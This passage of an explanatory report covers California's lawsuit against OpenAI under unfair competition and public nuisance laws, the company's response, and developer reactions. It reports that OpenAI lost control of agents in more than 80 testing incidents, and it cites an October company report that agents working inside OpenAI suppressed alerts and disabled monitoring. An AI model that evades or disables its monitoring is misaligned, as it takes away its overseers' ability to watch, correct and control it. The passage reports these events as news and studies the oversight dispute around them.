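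Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. He sued on 16 November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law.

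Like the February allegation, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. But it also distinguishes the models OpenAI releases, which have safeguards, from the experimental models it tests without them. Codex customers used the released models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Since July, OpenAI had published technical reports on the attack, isolated its tests more strictly, added monitoring and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

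Bonta also cited OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disputed safeguards were supposed to address a similar danger. The report makes the critics' concern about internal use look well founded, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex behaved this way eight months earlier.

None of the coverage of the SB 53 dispute links it to developers' choice between Codex and Claude Code. Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had violated the law, but recommended in the same post that serious users try Codex. The Pentagon contract, by contrast, prompted a boycott campaign. Most programmers were more concerned about risks to their own files than about a framework for OpenAI's internal use of a model.
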